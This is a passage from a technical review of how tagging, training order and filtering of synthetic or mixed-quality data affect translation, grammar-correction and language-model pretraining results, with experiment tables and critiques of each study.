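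Lai, Ploeger and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation*, found a similar trade-off in English-to-Dutch translation of books. They combined 4.9 million sentence pairs human-translated into Dutch with the same number back-translated from original Dutch, and gave each group its own tag. A score for varied vocabulary rose from 90.4 to 96.8, slightly above the 96.0 of human translators. Accuracy fell on all four automatic measures (BLEU and three scores from trained neural networks). For example, the tagged system translated "community hikes" as a Dutch word meaning "community bicycles", which adds variety but is wrong.

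With only 1 million back-translated sentences, the system lost less accuracy and still scored 95.8 for vocabulary. The amount of data changed along with the tags, so the study can't isolate the effect of the tags, and it had no human ratings of quality. Lai and colleagues further trained the model to improve separate scores for naturalness and accuracy. This produced a smaller vocabulary gain, to 93.3, but avoided the overall loss of accuracy. Tagging includes no such check on accuracy, so someone translating a contract may not want the style that suits a novel.

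## Synthetic data first, natural data last in translation and text correction

Ordering the data makes tags unnecessary, because the model finishes training on the synthetic pairs before it trains on the human-made ones. In *Tag-less Back-Translation*, Idris Abdulmumin and two colleagues compared this schedule with tagging on the same data.

### Ordering compared with tagging

For translation into English, the researchers treated synthetic pairs as text from another subject area and fine-tuned the model on the natural ones.

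1. Back-translate three English sentences for every natural pair.
2. Learn one vocabulary of word pieces from the synthetic and natural text together.
3. Train the final model on the synthetic pairs alone until it stops improving.
4. Continue on the natural pairs alone, again until it stops improving.

The table gives the BLEU score of the best checkpoint (saved version) of each model.

| Training | Vietnamese to English | German to English |
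|---|---|---|
| Natural pairs only | 21.19 | 20.30 |
| Mixed, no tag | 24.46 | 25.11 |
| Mixed, synthetic pairs tagged | 24.76 | 27.49 |
| Synthetic first, natural last | 26.53 | 28.31 |

Ordering beat tagging by 1.8 points in Vietnamese and 0.8 in German, without more training. In Vietnamese, both methods reached their best checkpoint at 165,000 steps. In German, ordering reached its best at 155,000 steps and tagging at 205,000. Averaging the weights of each run's last eight checkpoints gave similar leads of 1.8 and 1.1 points.

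The German result also shows that a poor first stage can still be useful. The German reverse model scored only about 10 BLEU, and the final model's best score after the synthetic stage was 5.43. After training on the natural pairs, however, the final model scored 8 points higher than a model trained on those pairs from scratch.

These experiments were small, with 133,317 natural pairs for Vietnamese and 153,348 for German. They used two-layer recurrent networks, an older design than the Transformers in leading systems of the time. The learning rate was constant, which favours ordering according to the theory. The natural pairs and the test sentences came from the same collections of transcribed talks, while the back-translated English came from a news translation competition. The last stage therefore moved the model towards the subject matter of the test as well as towards human-made data,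 and the experiments can't separate the two effects.

### The reversed order

The researchers also continued training the Vietnamese model on synthetic pairs after it had finished training on natural ones. Its best score fell from 21.19 to 18.95. The matching run in the usual order, without the shared vocabulary, reached 25.16.

Both runs used the same two sets of pairs in two separate stages, so neither the extra data nor switching data halfway explains the 6.2-point gap. The runs differ in which set came last. When the synthetic pairs came last, most of the drop happened quickly. The first checkpoint after the switch scored 20.00, the second 17.60, and later ones stayed around 18. A model trained only on synthetic pairs reached 17.85, so little of the natural data's advantage survived.

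### The shared vocabulary

Ordering beat tagging in both languages only with the shared vocabulary. In an earlier version, the researchers learned the word pieces from the synthetic text alone and updated the vocabulary before the natural stage. That version scored 25.16 in both languages, which was 0.4 points above tagging in Vietnamese but 2.3 points below it in German.

The shared vocabulary therefore added 1.4 points in Vietnamese and 3.2 in German. When the vocabulary changes between stages, some of what the model has learned about word pieces no longer applies. In German, the first checkpoint of the natural stage scored 21.32 with the shared vocabulary and 9.84 without it. The mixed and tagged systems avoided this problem because they trained on one combined data set. A developer who adds a synthetic stage to an existing pipeline has to choose a shared vocabulary before training to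 get the same benefit.

### More synthetic data, and both remedies together

The researchers varied the amount of synthetic data for Vietnamese. These are the BLEU scores with averaged weights.

| Synthetic pairs per natural pair | Tagged | Synthetic first, natural last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.73 | 26.15 |
| 3 | 25.05 | 26.83 |
| 5 | 25.47 | 27.14 |

Ordering led at every ratio, but its lead shrank from 3.4 points to 1.7. The 3.4-point lead is probably inflated, because the tagged model peaked at 23.51 halfway through training and had declined by the time the averaging began. The researchers concluded that tagging stops benefiting from more synthetic data once synthetic pairs outnumber natural ones by more than three to one. They based this on a 0.14-point drop in the best checkpoint's score, but the averaged score rose by 0.42, so the conclusion is weak.

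They also combined tags with ordering by taking the tagged model trained on five synthetic pairs per natural pair and training it further on natural pairs alone. Its best checkpoint improved from 24.62 to 25.55, still well below the 26.91 for ordering alone. After another 25,000 steps, the score had dropped to 23.15. The tagged model had already seen the natural pairs many times, so the extra stage may have taught it little and then made it overfit. The theory predicts such a decline when the last stage is too long for a small natural sample.

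A later study by Abdulmumin and colleagues, which found no benefit from tagging forward translations, also tested ordering. For English to German, the best checkpoints scored 20.48 with plain mixing, 20.72 with a tag and 20.77 with ordering, so ordering helped about as little as the tag when a machine wrote the target sentences. For English to Vietnamese, ordering scored higher than mixing by 0.25 points on the best checkpoint and 0.9 with averaged weights.

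The same study tested whether ordering helps mainly when synthetic data is bad. With German-to-English pairs from the weak reverse model, ordering beat mixing by only 0.2 points. With pairs from an improved reverse model, which scored about 21 BLEU, the gain was 1.0 points. The ordered score with the weak model matches the earlier run without the shared vocabulary, so a change in vocabulary may account for part of the difference. Still, these results don't suggest that ordering becomes unnecessary as synthetic data improves.

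### Correcting grammar

Grammatical error correction resembles translation from faulty English into correct English. Learners' sentences paired with corrections are scarce, but a program can insert errors into any correct sentence. The human-written sentence is then the target, and the version with errors is the source, as in back-translation.

Kiyono, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Incorporating Pseudo Data into Grammatical Error Correction*, compared mixing synthetic and natural data with training on them in order, as the amount of synthetic data grew. They had 561,410 natural pairs and made synthetic ones by using a reverse model to add errors to Wikipedia sentences. The score is F0.5, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of the model's corrections that are right) with recall (the share of errors it corrects), giving more weight to precision.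 Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Synthetic pairs | Mixed with natural pairs | Synthetic first, natural last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| 1.4 million | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| 14 million | 40.3 | 44.5 |
| 70 million | – | 45.9 |

With 1.4 million synthetic pairs, training on synthetic data first and natural data last worked about as well as mixing the two. Ten times as much synthetic data did not improve the mixed model but added 3.4 points to the ordered one. Kiyono and colleagues suggest that synthetic pairs outweigh natural ones in a large mixture, and the proportions support this, since the natural share falls from 29% to 4%. Even the smaller mixture raised recall from 23.1 to 30.8 but lowered precision from 46.6 to 43.8, as one would expect of a model that had learned to overcorrect.

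This is stronger evidence for ordering than the translation experiments, because the models were large Transformers and the researchers repeated every run. It shows that ordering beats unmarked mixing, but not that it beats tagging, which they did not try. They also do not report repeating the natural pairs more often in the mixture, a simpler way to stop synthetic pairs from dominating. In the last stage, they also switched the ordered models to a different optimizer (the rule for updating the weights).

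A second method of generating errors suggests what a tag might have done. A program deleted words, inserted random ones and replaced about half with a placeholder, which made the results easy to tell apart from learners' sentences. In the 1.4-million mixture, this noise scored 41.0, slightly better than the more realistic errors from the reverse model. When synthetic data came first and natural data last, the realistic errors gave better results for the same amount of data. This pattern is consistent with the noise acting as a tag, which helps when the sources are mixed but is unnecessary when the training order already separates them.

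Kiyono and colleagues also tested keeping some synthetic data in the last stage. After training on 70 million synthetic pairs, they added 250,000 noised pairs to the natural ones, and the score did not improve. Their final system therefore used only natural pairs in the last stage. It scored 61.3 on a standard test set, compared with 56.8 for the best earlier single model.

### Tags and staged training at large scale

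Meta's project *No Language Left Behind* tested both tags and staged training, although its stages sorted data by language rather than origin. One comparison adds to the gains from tagging already described. In translation from English, a model trained on human-translated text and tagged mined text averaged 43.8 chrF++. The untagged model in the earlier comparison scored a point less, although it was also trained on two kinds of back-translated text. In translation into English, the untagged model scored 0.9 points more. Its mined text was also untagged, so back-translation may not explain all of its lower score in translation from English.

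The project added language pairs to training in stages to reduce overfitting. A language with few sentence pairs reaches its best score early and then gets worse as training repeats the same sentences, while a language with many sentence pairs keeps improving. The researchers first trained a model on all the data and noted when each language pair began to overfit. They then restarted training and added each group of language pairs late enough that training would end at about the point where that group began to overfit.

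In tests on 53 languages, the benefit depended on what else protected the model. With ordinary regularization (methods that limit overfitting), staging raised scores from English by 0.8 points for the languages with the least data and by nothing for those with plenty. With a stronger method, which randomly switches off parts of the network, it lowered the average from English by 0.4. On the full set of 202 languages, staging helped even with the stronger method:

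| Schedule | Average, all directions | Into English, languages with least data |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from the start | 47.6 | 52.5 |
| Two phases, by amount of data | 48.4 | 54.4 |
| Four phases, by onset of overfitting | 48.5 | 55.6 |

The researchers think the full set benefited because so many of its languages have very little data. The results support saving scarce data for late in training, which is one of the two arguments for putting natural data last. The results are not evidence for or against the other argument, that late natural data removes synthetic faults, because each phase could contain both natural and synthetic pairs.

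In another experiment in the project, training on synthetic data first gave worse results. The synthetic task was denoising, in which a program damages a sentence and the model has to restore the original. Training on denoising first and translation second scored 42.6 for translation from English and 52.3 for translation into English, compared with 43.3 and 53.5 for training on translation alone. Mixing the two tasks throughout scored 43.5 and 54.4. All three models saw the same amount of translation data, so the early denoising hurt performance. The researchers conclude that the two tasks are too different for the model to recover from the first stage during the second. Mixing may have avoided this harm because the model can tell from a damaged sentence which task it belongs to. Adding a final stage of translation alone to the mixed training barely changed the scores.

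In the grammar experiments, by contrast, both stages had the same task, and only the source of the errors differed. Training on synthetic data first and natural data last is probably safer under that condition.

### Synthetic parallel data since 2025

Recent translation systems usually start from a model already trained on many languages, and they often use synthetic pairs generated by a large language model. None of the recent studies below repeats the direct comparison of tagging, ordering and mixing, but several test one part of it.

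In *Bemba Speech Translation*, Al Farouq, Wassie and Moslem (2025) removed the tag from a current system. They fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter version of Meta's translation model on back-translations and 82,371 natural pairs in English and Bemba, a Zambian language.

| Back-translated pairs | Tag | General test set, BLEU | Test set like the natural data, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.13 | 27.83 |
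| 85,155, unfiltered | Yes | 20.96 | 28.17 |
| 20,121, filtered | Yes | 19.82 | 28.04 |
| 20,121, filtered | No | 21.67 | 27.82 |

On the general test set, the tag lowered the score by 1.85 points. Al Farouq and colleagues suggest that the filtered pairs were good enough not to need it. But the tag helped slightly on the other test set, and quality alone doesn't explain that difference. Subject matter might explain it, because the natural pairs were conversations about pictures. The model would also have learned to associate a missing tag with that kind of talk, which is wrong for general text. Adding the tag to the general test sentences would check this, but the researchers don't report trying it. They also didn't train on the unfiltered pairs without a tag, though a tag should matter most for those pairs.

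Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, got large gains without provenance tags or synthetic-to-natural ordering. They trained 3-billion-parameter language models on 1,000 natural pairs and 40,000 unpaired sentences in each language. Training alternated one step on natural pairs with four on back-translations the model had just produced, using the same plain instruction to translate for both. For English to Swahili, this raised a neural quality score from 42.1 to 67.2. Training on ten times as many natural pairs, with no back-translation, gave a score of 57.4. Training first on the unpaired sentences as ordinary text, then on the natural pairs, gave 46.5.

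Going by the reported running times, the best back-translation runs used about 24 times as many GPU hours as that last schedule, so the comparison is not compute-matched. For Odia, an Indian language in the same study, the sentences treated as natural were machine translations by Google's Gemini, although back-translation also did better on a human-translated test set. The proportions still mattered, since eight synthetic steps per natural step did worse than two for Odia and worse than four for Sanskrit. Frequent natural steps may provide some of the benefit of a natural last stage, but Bathla and colleagues did not compare the two.

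They did confirm that the human text should stay on the target side. When the model trained on its own translations into Odia instead, 99% of its output contained no Odia script. A stronger generator makes synthetic targets more practical. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), which covers Google's translation models, describes generating 128 outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash for each source sentence and selecting the best with an automatic quality score. This selection removes faults before training, leaving fewer for a tag or a later stage to correct.

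Staged training remains common, but developers do not always put natural data last. In *Climbing the Ladder* (2026), a Sicilian system trains on machine translations into Sicilian and finishes on text from Arba Sicula, a Sicilian-language journal. One variant starts with the lowest-scoring synthetic pairs to expose the model to a wide range of dialects first. *Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation* (2026) reverses the order, starting with human-made sentence pairs and finishing with filtered document translations by a language model, because the system has to translate whole documents.

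Ending on synthetic data did not always cause the damage seen in the Vietnamese experiment. *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports fine-tuning two existing translation systems on pairs made by a language model. Its scores use chrF, a simpler version of chrF++.

| Direction | OPUS-MT before | OPUS-MT after | NLLB before | NLLB after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
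| Finnish to Somali | 26.3 | 41.1 | 40.3 | 42.3 |
| Somali to Finnish | 15.9 | 37.5 | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| Finnish to Ukrainian | 50.6 | 49.4 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Ukrainian to Finnish | 55.2 | 53.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |

Only OPUS-MT on Ukrainian, which had the highest starting scores, got worse. A model trained on the synthetic pairs alone scored 42.0 and 46.0 in the two Ukrainian directions, well below OPUS-MT's starting point. For Somali, the synthetic pairs were much better than what OPUS-MT had learned before. So whether synthetic data can safely come last seems to depend on how good it is compared with the model's earlier training. A developer can check this by training a small model on the synthetic pairs alone.

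## Source and quality tags in language model training

Developers of language models put the tag at the start of each document. Most tag nearly all documents, regardless of quality, whereas tagged back-translation marks only the machine-made sentences. The pretraining experiments below test whether labels for source or quality help a language model, and whether the benefit remains when the user's prompt has no label. None of them uses a tag specifically for machine-written text.

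### Web addresses with a cooldown

Gao and colleagues call their version of metadata conditioning MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". They shorten each web address to its domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, and mask it in the loss. The cooldown is the last 10% of training, which has no tags. It uses different documents from the tagged phase and continues the same learning-rate schedule.

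Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM, a web corpus already filtered by a quality classifier. They tested it without addresses on ten sets of questions, mostly about general knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples in each prompt. It averaged 56.7, compared with 55.7 for standard training on the same amount of text. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average.

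Perplexity did not improve (13.3 with MeCo, 13.2 with standard training), so the higher test scores did not come from better prediction of web text in general. Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but fell by 1.6 on a test of social reasoning. With 1,000 questions per test, a difference of a point or two on any one test could be chance.

The researchers ran each setting once. To estimate the variation between runs, they repeated the last 10% of standard training on three different samples of text and got scores of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. This check misses any variation that arises in the first 90%. MeCo scored higher in all six combinations of model size and corpus they tried, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, which is better evidence that it helps. The smallest gain was for the smallest model, with 600 million parameters.

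The model needs some plain text, without addresses, during training. When every training document had an address, the model averaged only 50.3 when tested without them, well below standard training. Spreading the 10% of plain text evenly through the run gave 56.4. A cooldown of 20% did as well as one of 10%, and a cooldown of 30% scored 56.2.

### What an address contributes

Gao and colleagues also varied the text in front of the documents, keeping the cooldown.

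| Text before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training) | 55.7 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain name for the commonest 0.2% of addresses, otherwise "unknown" | 56.4 |
| A topic of two or three words | 56.6 |

Labeling every page from a site with the same meaningless random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", worked as well as using the site's real name. The model therefore benefits from labels that show which documents belong together, even if the labels themselves have no meaning. Topic labels written by another language model worked about as well, but producing them took roughly as much computing time as training the model itself.

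The researchers offer two possible explanations. The model may learn which groups deserve more weight, or it may only organise better what it learns, without learning which groups are good. They do not report a run with addresses shuffled among the documents, which would have shown whether the grouping has to be correct.

The cooldown does not erase what the model has learned about addresses. The researchers invented a suitable address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, and put it before the questions. This raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 and barely changed the standard model's. The choice of address mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model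 also generated less toxic text when it started from Wikipedia's address. If the tags were random strings instead of addresses, a developer probably could not invent new ones in this way, because the model would have no basis for interpreting an unfamiliar string.

### A second group's results

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared web addresses with other labels, including quality scores and topics. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and placed each label between two reserved tokens. They left the label empty for 10% of the text throughout training instead of using a cooldown. The quality score was a classifier's rating of educational value from 0 to 5, and the topic label combined one of 24 subjects with one of 24 formats.

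The table gives the average over nine tests, with no label at test time.

| Label in training | Five worked examples | No worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Always empty | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| Quality score | 46.6 | 45.8 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| Address and quality score | 46.1 | 45.8 |
| All three | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| Address, then cooldown (MeCo) | 46.7 | 46.2 |

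With worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels did not reduce the number of tokens needed, and adding either to the address cancelled its benefit. Fan and colleagues suggest that the groups a model infers from addresses may conflict with the groups a classifier assigns.

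Without worked examples, even addresses made almost no difference. The researchers connect this to Higuchi and colleagues' experiments with artificial grammars, where training with tags hurt performance on short prompts and helped slightly on long ones.

Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the MeCo result. They mention differences in data, models and test software. Their peak learning rate was also a tenth of the one Gao and colleagues used for models of this size, which may have left the model less able to adapt to plain text in the cooldown. The two groups agree that addresses can add about a point, but each saw this gain most clearly with its own way of mixing in plain text.

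### Finer labels, and labels after the text

The same group tested quality and topic labels again in *Beyond URLs*, with the same model size and corpus. FineWeb-Edu contains no pages rated below 3, so the quality score in the first study had only three possible values. Here they also used the classifier's unrounded score, written as a two-digit number from about 25 to 50. For topics, they replaced the 576 fixed combinations with a free-form description of each page, written by a language model.

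In another variant, the label came after the text and was included in the loss, so the model had to predict the label from the document it had just read. The standard model averages 46.7.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
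| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |

The results for settings that beat standard training are averages of three runs, which makes them firmer than the first study's. With two-digit quality scores, as with addresses, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion. The first study's conclusion about quality scores therefore applies to coarse ones.

A label after the text cannot help the model predict that text, so its benefit must have another cause. The researchers suggest that learning to predict the label encourages the model to keep track of topic and quality as it reads. Training with the best of these labels matched standard training with 80 billion tokens. The two-digit score did not help in this position, although the model learned to predict it accurately. The researchers suspect that the model specialised too much in predicting the score.

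Putting the same five new tokens before every text, in the same order, raised the average by 0.4, to 47.1. The gain is small, but it is a large fraction of the 1.0 gained from web addresses. It is hard to reconcile with the theory that tags help by carrying information about a document, because identical tokens carry none. An empty label and the bare string "https://" had both failed to help. The model attended to the five tokens differently in good and bad documents, so it may have used them to record its own estimate of quality.

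The model attended heavily to "https://", the part of the address that is useless by itself. The domain name alone scored 47.2 and the rest of the address 46.9. Heavy attention to a tag is therefore poor evidence that the tag matters, so the attention figures for tagged back-translation also call for caution.

Developers have started to use such labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 11 billion active parameters. Its developers put a readable line before the training text that gave the text's type, language, subject area and source. They included this line in the loss at first and masked it later because they assumed the model had learned to use it by then.

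### Quality labels from a judge model

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, reports much larger gains from quality labels. The method tags each document with a judge's opinion of it.

1. A language model (Qwen3-30B-A3B) reads the document and scores it from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency.
2. It also gives an overall score from 1 to 5 and a critique of one or two sentences.
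3. The overall score becomes one of five labels: low, medium-low, medium, medium-high or high.
4. The label goes before the document as ordinary text, and the model trains on both, with the label included in the loss.
5. At test time, the researchers put a label before each question.

In the main experiment, the researchers took a 7.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 95 billion tokens and continued its training on about 106 billion tokens from Dolmino, a mixture of web pages, mathematics, code and other material. They labelled only two collections, Crane Math and Crane Code, which make up about 15% of the corpus. The model averaged 53.1 over eight tests, compared with 46.8 after the same training without labels. For a model trained from scratch on this mixture, labels raised the average from 43.1 to 48.7.

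Labelling the whole corpus gave almost the same average, 53.2, but only because the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, jumped to 68.5. Dolmino contains the GSM8K training problems. On the other seven tests, labelling everything averaged 51.1, compared with 54.7 for labelling only the two collections. Cui and colleagues think the judge's scores are less reliable on ordinary web text.

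They also labelled data for a 12-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens. They continued training it on up to 34 billion tokens of mathematics or code.

| Checkpoint and test | Before | After training without labels | After training with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion, GSM8K | 82.9 | 77.9 | 84.2 |
| 12 trillion, MATH | 56.7 | 60.0 | 66.9 |
| 12 trillion, HumanEval (code) | 43.8 | 55.2 | 65.8 |
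| 12 trillion, MBPP (code) | 49.1 | 62.0 | 64.5 |
| 18 trillion, GSM8K | 92.1 | 78.3 | 87.5 |
| 18 trillion, MATH | 77.6 | 66.1 | 69.6 |
| 18 trillion, HumanEval (code) | 59.0 | 59.7 | 70.0 |
| 18 trillion, MBPP (code) | 59.6 | 60.0 | 55.3 |

Training with labels led to better scores than training without them in seven of the eight comparisons. At 18 trillion tokens, however, both kinds of training left the model worse at mathematics than it was before this stage, although the decline was smaller with labels.

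Labels produced smaller gains in fine-tuning, between 0.8 and 1.7 points on three data sets. The researchers attribute this to others having already curated the data, which left less difference in quality for the labels to mark.

Cui and colleagues included the judge's computation in the total, and the labelled model still reached some scores with up to 2.8 times less computation.

### The label at test time

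The gain on Dolmino appears only when the model is given a label at test time. The averages below are all from the same trained model.

| Label before the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8 |
| Low | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 |
| Medium | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 53.1 |
| High | 51.7 |

When prompted without a label, the model trained with labels did exactly as well as one trained without them. This agrees with the mixture formula, in which the answer to an unlabelled question is a weighted average of the answers for every quality level. Adding the label to the prompt selects one of the better levels.

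The researchers tried every label on the tests themselves and reported the best result. This selection favours the labelled model, even though they gave the ordinary model the same choice. It accounts for little of the gain, because a developer who always chose "high" would still score 51.7.

A prompt can achieve some of the same effect without any labels in training. In a second version of the method, the researchers put the judge's critique before each training document and a flattering critique before each test question. The model trained on critiques averaged 55.7. The ordinary model averaged 46.8 without a critique and 49.6 with the critique that worked best for it, so about a third of the apparent improvement came from the wording of the prompt.

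Most people will never type a quality label, but a developer can insert one automatically. In the November 2026 method of Castillo and colleagues, the model produces its own tags. As it writes, it predicts which of 844 features, such as topics and styles, the next stretch of text should have, and then conditions on that prediction. In theory, a tag the model predicts itself adds no information, so the benefit is that someone can override the prediction to control the text.

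### Tagging compared with filtering

Deleting poor documents might be simpler than labeling them by quality. Cui and colleagues tested deletion on Crane Math, a 5.9-billion-token collection. They trained the 7.5-billion-parameter model on documents rated high, on the top two tiers, or on the top three, making one to eight passes over each set, and compared the results at equal computation.

Keeping more tiers gave better scores on both mathematics tests, and the advantage grew with more training. With only the top tier, scores began to fall beyond about 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By then, training had repeated the same documents several times, and the model was probably overfitting.

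The test left out the two lowest quality tiers, so it shows that medium-quality documents are worth keeping but not whether poor ones are. All three versions also carried labels, so the experiment cannot show that the labels made the extra documents useful. A larger and more varied collection might have helped just as much without them.

There is good evidence that a large enough model can learn well from mixed-quality text without tags. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on 670 million tokens of untagged raw web text and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They repeated each data set many times and measured the loss on two cleaned web corpora and one synthetic corpus. For models with at least 330 million parameters, training on the raw text eventually gave a lower loss than training on any of the filtered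 versions. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filtered versions, however long it trained.

Adding deliberately damaged text could also help. The researchers shuffled the words within extra web pages and added these pages to the raw text. With enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except in the largest mixture, where it had not caught up when training stopped. Mohri and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at separating the two kinds of text, and can then learn from the shuffled pages which words belong together. A large model may therefore make some of the distinctions that a tag would otherwise provide.

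This makes tags more useful when the model is small, when computation is limited or when poor text looks like good text. Mohri and colleagues say that false statements in polished prose could still do harm, although they found little such text in web data. Fluent synthetic text with errors fits that description. Computation is nearly always limited. For the full corpus of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on raw text would start to outperform training on text selected by one standard filter at around 10³⁰ operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is more than 700,000 times what the NVIDIA model had used after 18 trillion tokens.

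Gao and colleagues compared tagging with filtering without tags in a small experiment. A model trained on the top 70% of DCLM documents, ranked by a quality classifier, averaged 56.0, while one trained with MeCo on DCLM without this selection averaged 56.7. DCLM had already been filtered with the same classifier, so a second round had little left to remove.

### What a quality label measures

A common way to score web pages is to train a classifier to distinguish a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web text. A page's score is the probability that it came from the trusted set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, showed that this does not measure how closely a page resembles the trusted documents. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both would give page x the score

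s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding the page in the trusted set and on the web. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose one page has p_good = 0.02 and p_web = 0.04, and another has p_good = 0.001 and p_web = 0.0005. The second page is 20 times less typical of the trusted set, but it scores 0.67 and the first scores 0.33. A page can earn a high score mainly by being unlike the rest of the web.

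The experiments are consistent with this analysis. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on a test of school science questions, but beyond some point it usually made the model worse at predicting the trusted documents. In another experiment, the researchers built a large "good" set from the top 20% of web pages and used it to train a new classifier. A model trained on the new classifier's top 1% scored 53.8, and one trained directly on the good set scored 50.1. The good set was itself filtered web text, so the result partly compares strict with loose filtering.

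Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test of whether a score measures quality. If clean data is better for training, a model trained on it should predict even messy text better than a model trained on the messy text does. This mostly held when they created messy data by shuffling the words of some documents, but not for classifier scores, which they conclude are closer to a measure of style or subject.

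The labels in the pretraining experiments came instead from a language model that rated documents, or from a classifier trained to imitate such ratings. They have a similar weakness, since a low label does not necessarily mean that a document is wrong. For example, Cui and colleagues print a geometry exercise about the statement "If I live in Los Angeles, then I live in California." The exercise is entirely correct, but the rating model gave it 2 out of 5 for expertise and 3 overall because it is elementary.

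The same problem occurs with code. On the Swallow Code collection, the medium-low label worked best at test time, scoring 44.8 on HumanEval compared with 36.0 for the high label. Only about 3.5% of the documents had the top label, and the researchers describe them as templated and narrow in style. They suspect that the judge mistook conventional code for good code.

The Dolmino model had also learned to associate the label "high" with longer, more descriptive function names. The MBPP test checks a program by calling a function with a fixed name. With the label "high", the model used the wrong name in 58% of its answers, compared with 4% without a label, and its score fell from 49.6 to 21.8. When the researchers changed the test to supply the function's first line, the model scored 59.4 with "high", 61.5 with "low" and 52.1 without a label. For these problems, having a label mattered more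 than which quality it stated. Only Crane documents carried labels in this run, so a label may also have worked as a tag for clean mathematics and code.

### Tagging answers by the model that wrote them

Labeling documents by origin avoids the need to judge each one. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), an early example from fine-tuning, used about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. GPT-4, the stronger model at the time, wrote the answers in about 6,000 of them, and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. All the answers were synthetic, so the tag separated the stronger model's answers from the weaker model's.

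The researchers put the name of the generator into the speaker labels, such as "GPT4 User" and "GPT3 User". They also gave GPT-4 answers more weight in the loss. The weight grew exponentially with a reward, which was set to 1 for GPT-4 and to a lower fixed value for GPT-3.5. After training, the chat program always used the GPT-4 labels, so users did not need to supply a tag.

Their model started from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Over 90% of its training conversations came from GPT-3.5. On two tests in which a language model judges pairs of answers, it won 57.5% and 85.0% of comparisons with GPT-3.5, and it averaged 77.3% over three such tests. Vicuna 1.5, which was made by ordinary fine-tuning of the same Llama model, averaged 54.4%.

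The difference cannot be attributed to the tag alone, because the weighting and other training details also differed. GPT-4 also judged both tests and may have favoured answers in its own style. Still, the result shows that a model can learn from data in which a large majority of answers are weaker without being limited to their quality. Korbak and colleagues used a similar scheme earlier that year, with tokens that marked text as good or bad instead of naming the model.

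Tags had made no difference in forward translation, where the targets were also machine-written. Here the tags marked a larger contrast, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave noticeably different answers. The tag for the better answers was also always present at inference.

### Why the results on quality tags differ

The main experiments differ in how they used plain text in training and whether they supplied a label at test time. The scores come from different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

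| Label | Plain text in training | Standard model | Labels in training only | Labels in training and at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name (Gao and colleagues) | Last 10% | 55.7 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Full address (Fan and colleagues) | 10% throughout | 46.7 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Topic and format (Fan and colleagues) | 10% throughout | 46.7 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Quality, three levels (Fan and colleagues) | 10% throughout | 46.7 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
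| Quality, two digits (*Beyond URLs*) | 10% throughout | 46.7 | 47.3 | – |
| Quality, five levels (Cui and colleagues) | About 78%, none of it Crane | 46.8 | 46.8 | 53.1 |

Whether the prompt included a label at test time explains much of the conflict. In both groups' experiments, coarse quality labels raised scores only when the prompt included a label. The theory predicts this pattern, but it does not explain why addresses and fine-grained quality scores also improved answers to unlabelled questions. That gain must come from what the model learns during training, perhaps better internal representations of topic and quality.

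The size of the gain depends on the task. Fan and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice tests, in which the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. The largest gains in the NVIDIA experiments were in mathematics and code, where the model writes out a whole solution and has more room to imitate good or bad work. On Dolmino, labels added 7.5 to 13.3 points on each of the four mathematics and code tests, but an average of only 1.4 points on the four general tests, which is much closer to the effects Fan and colleagues measured.

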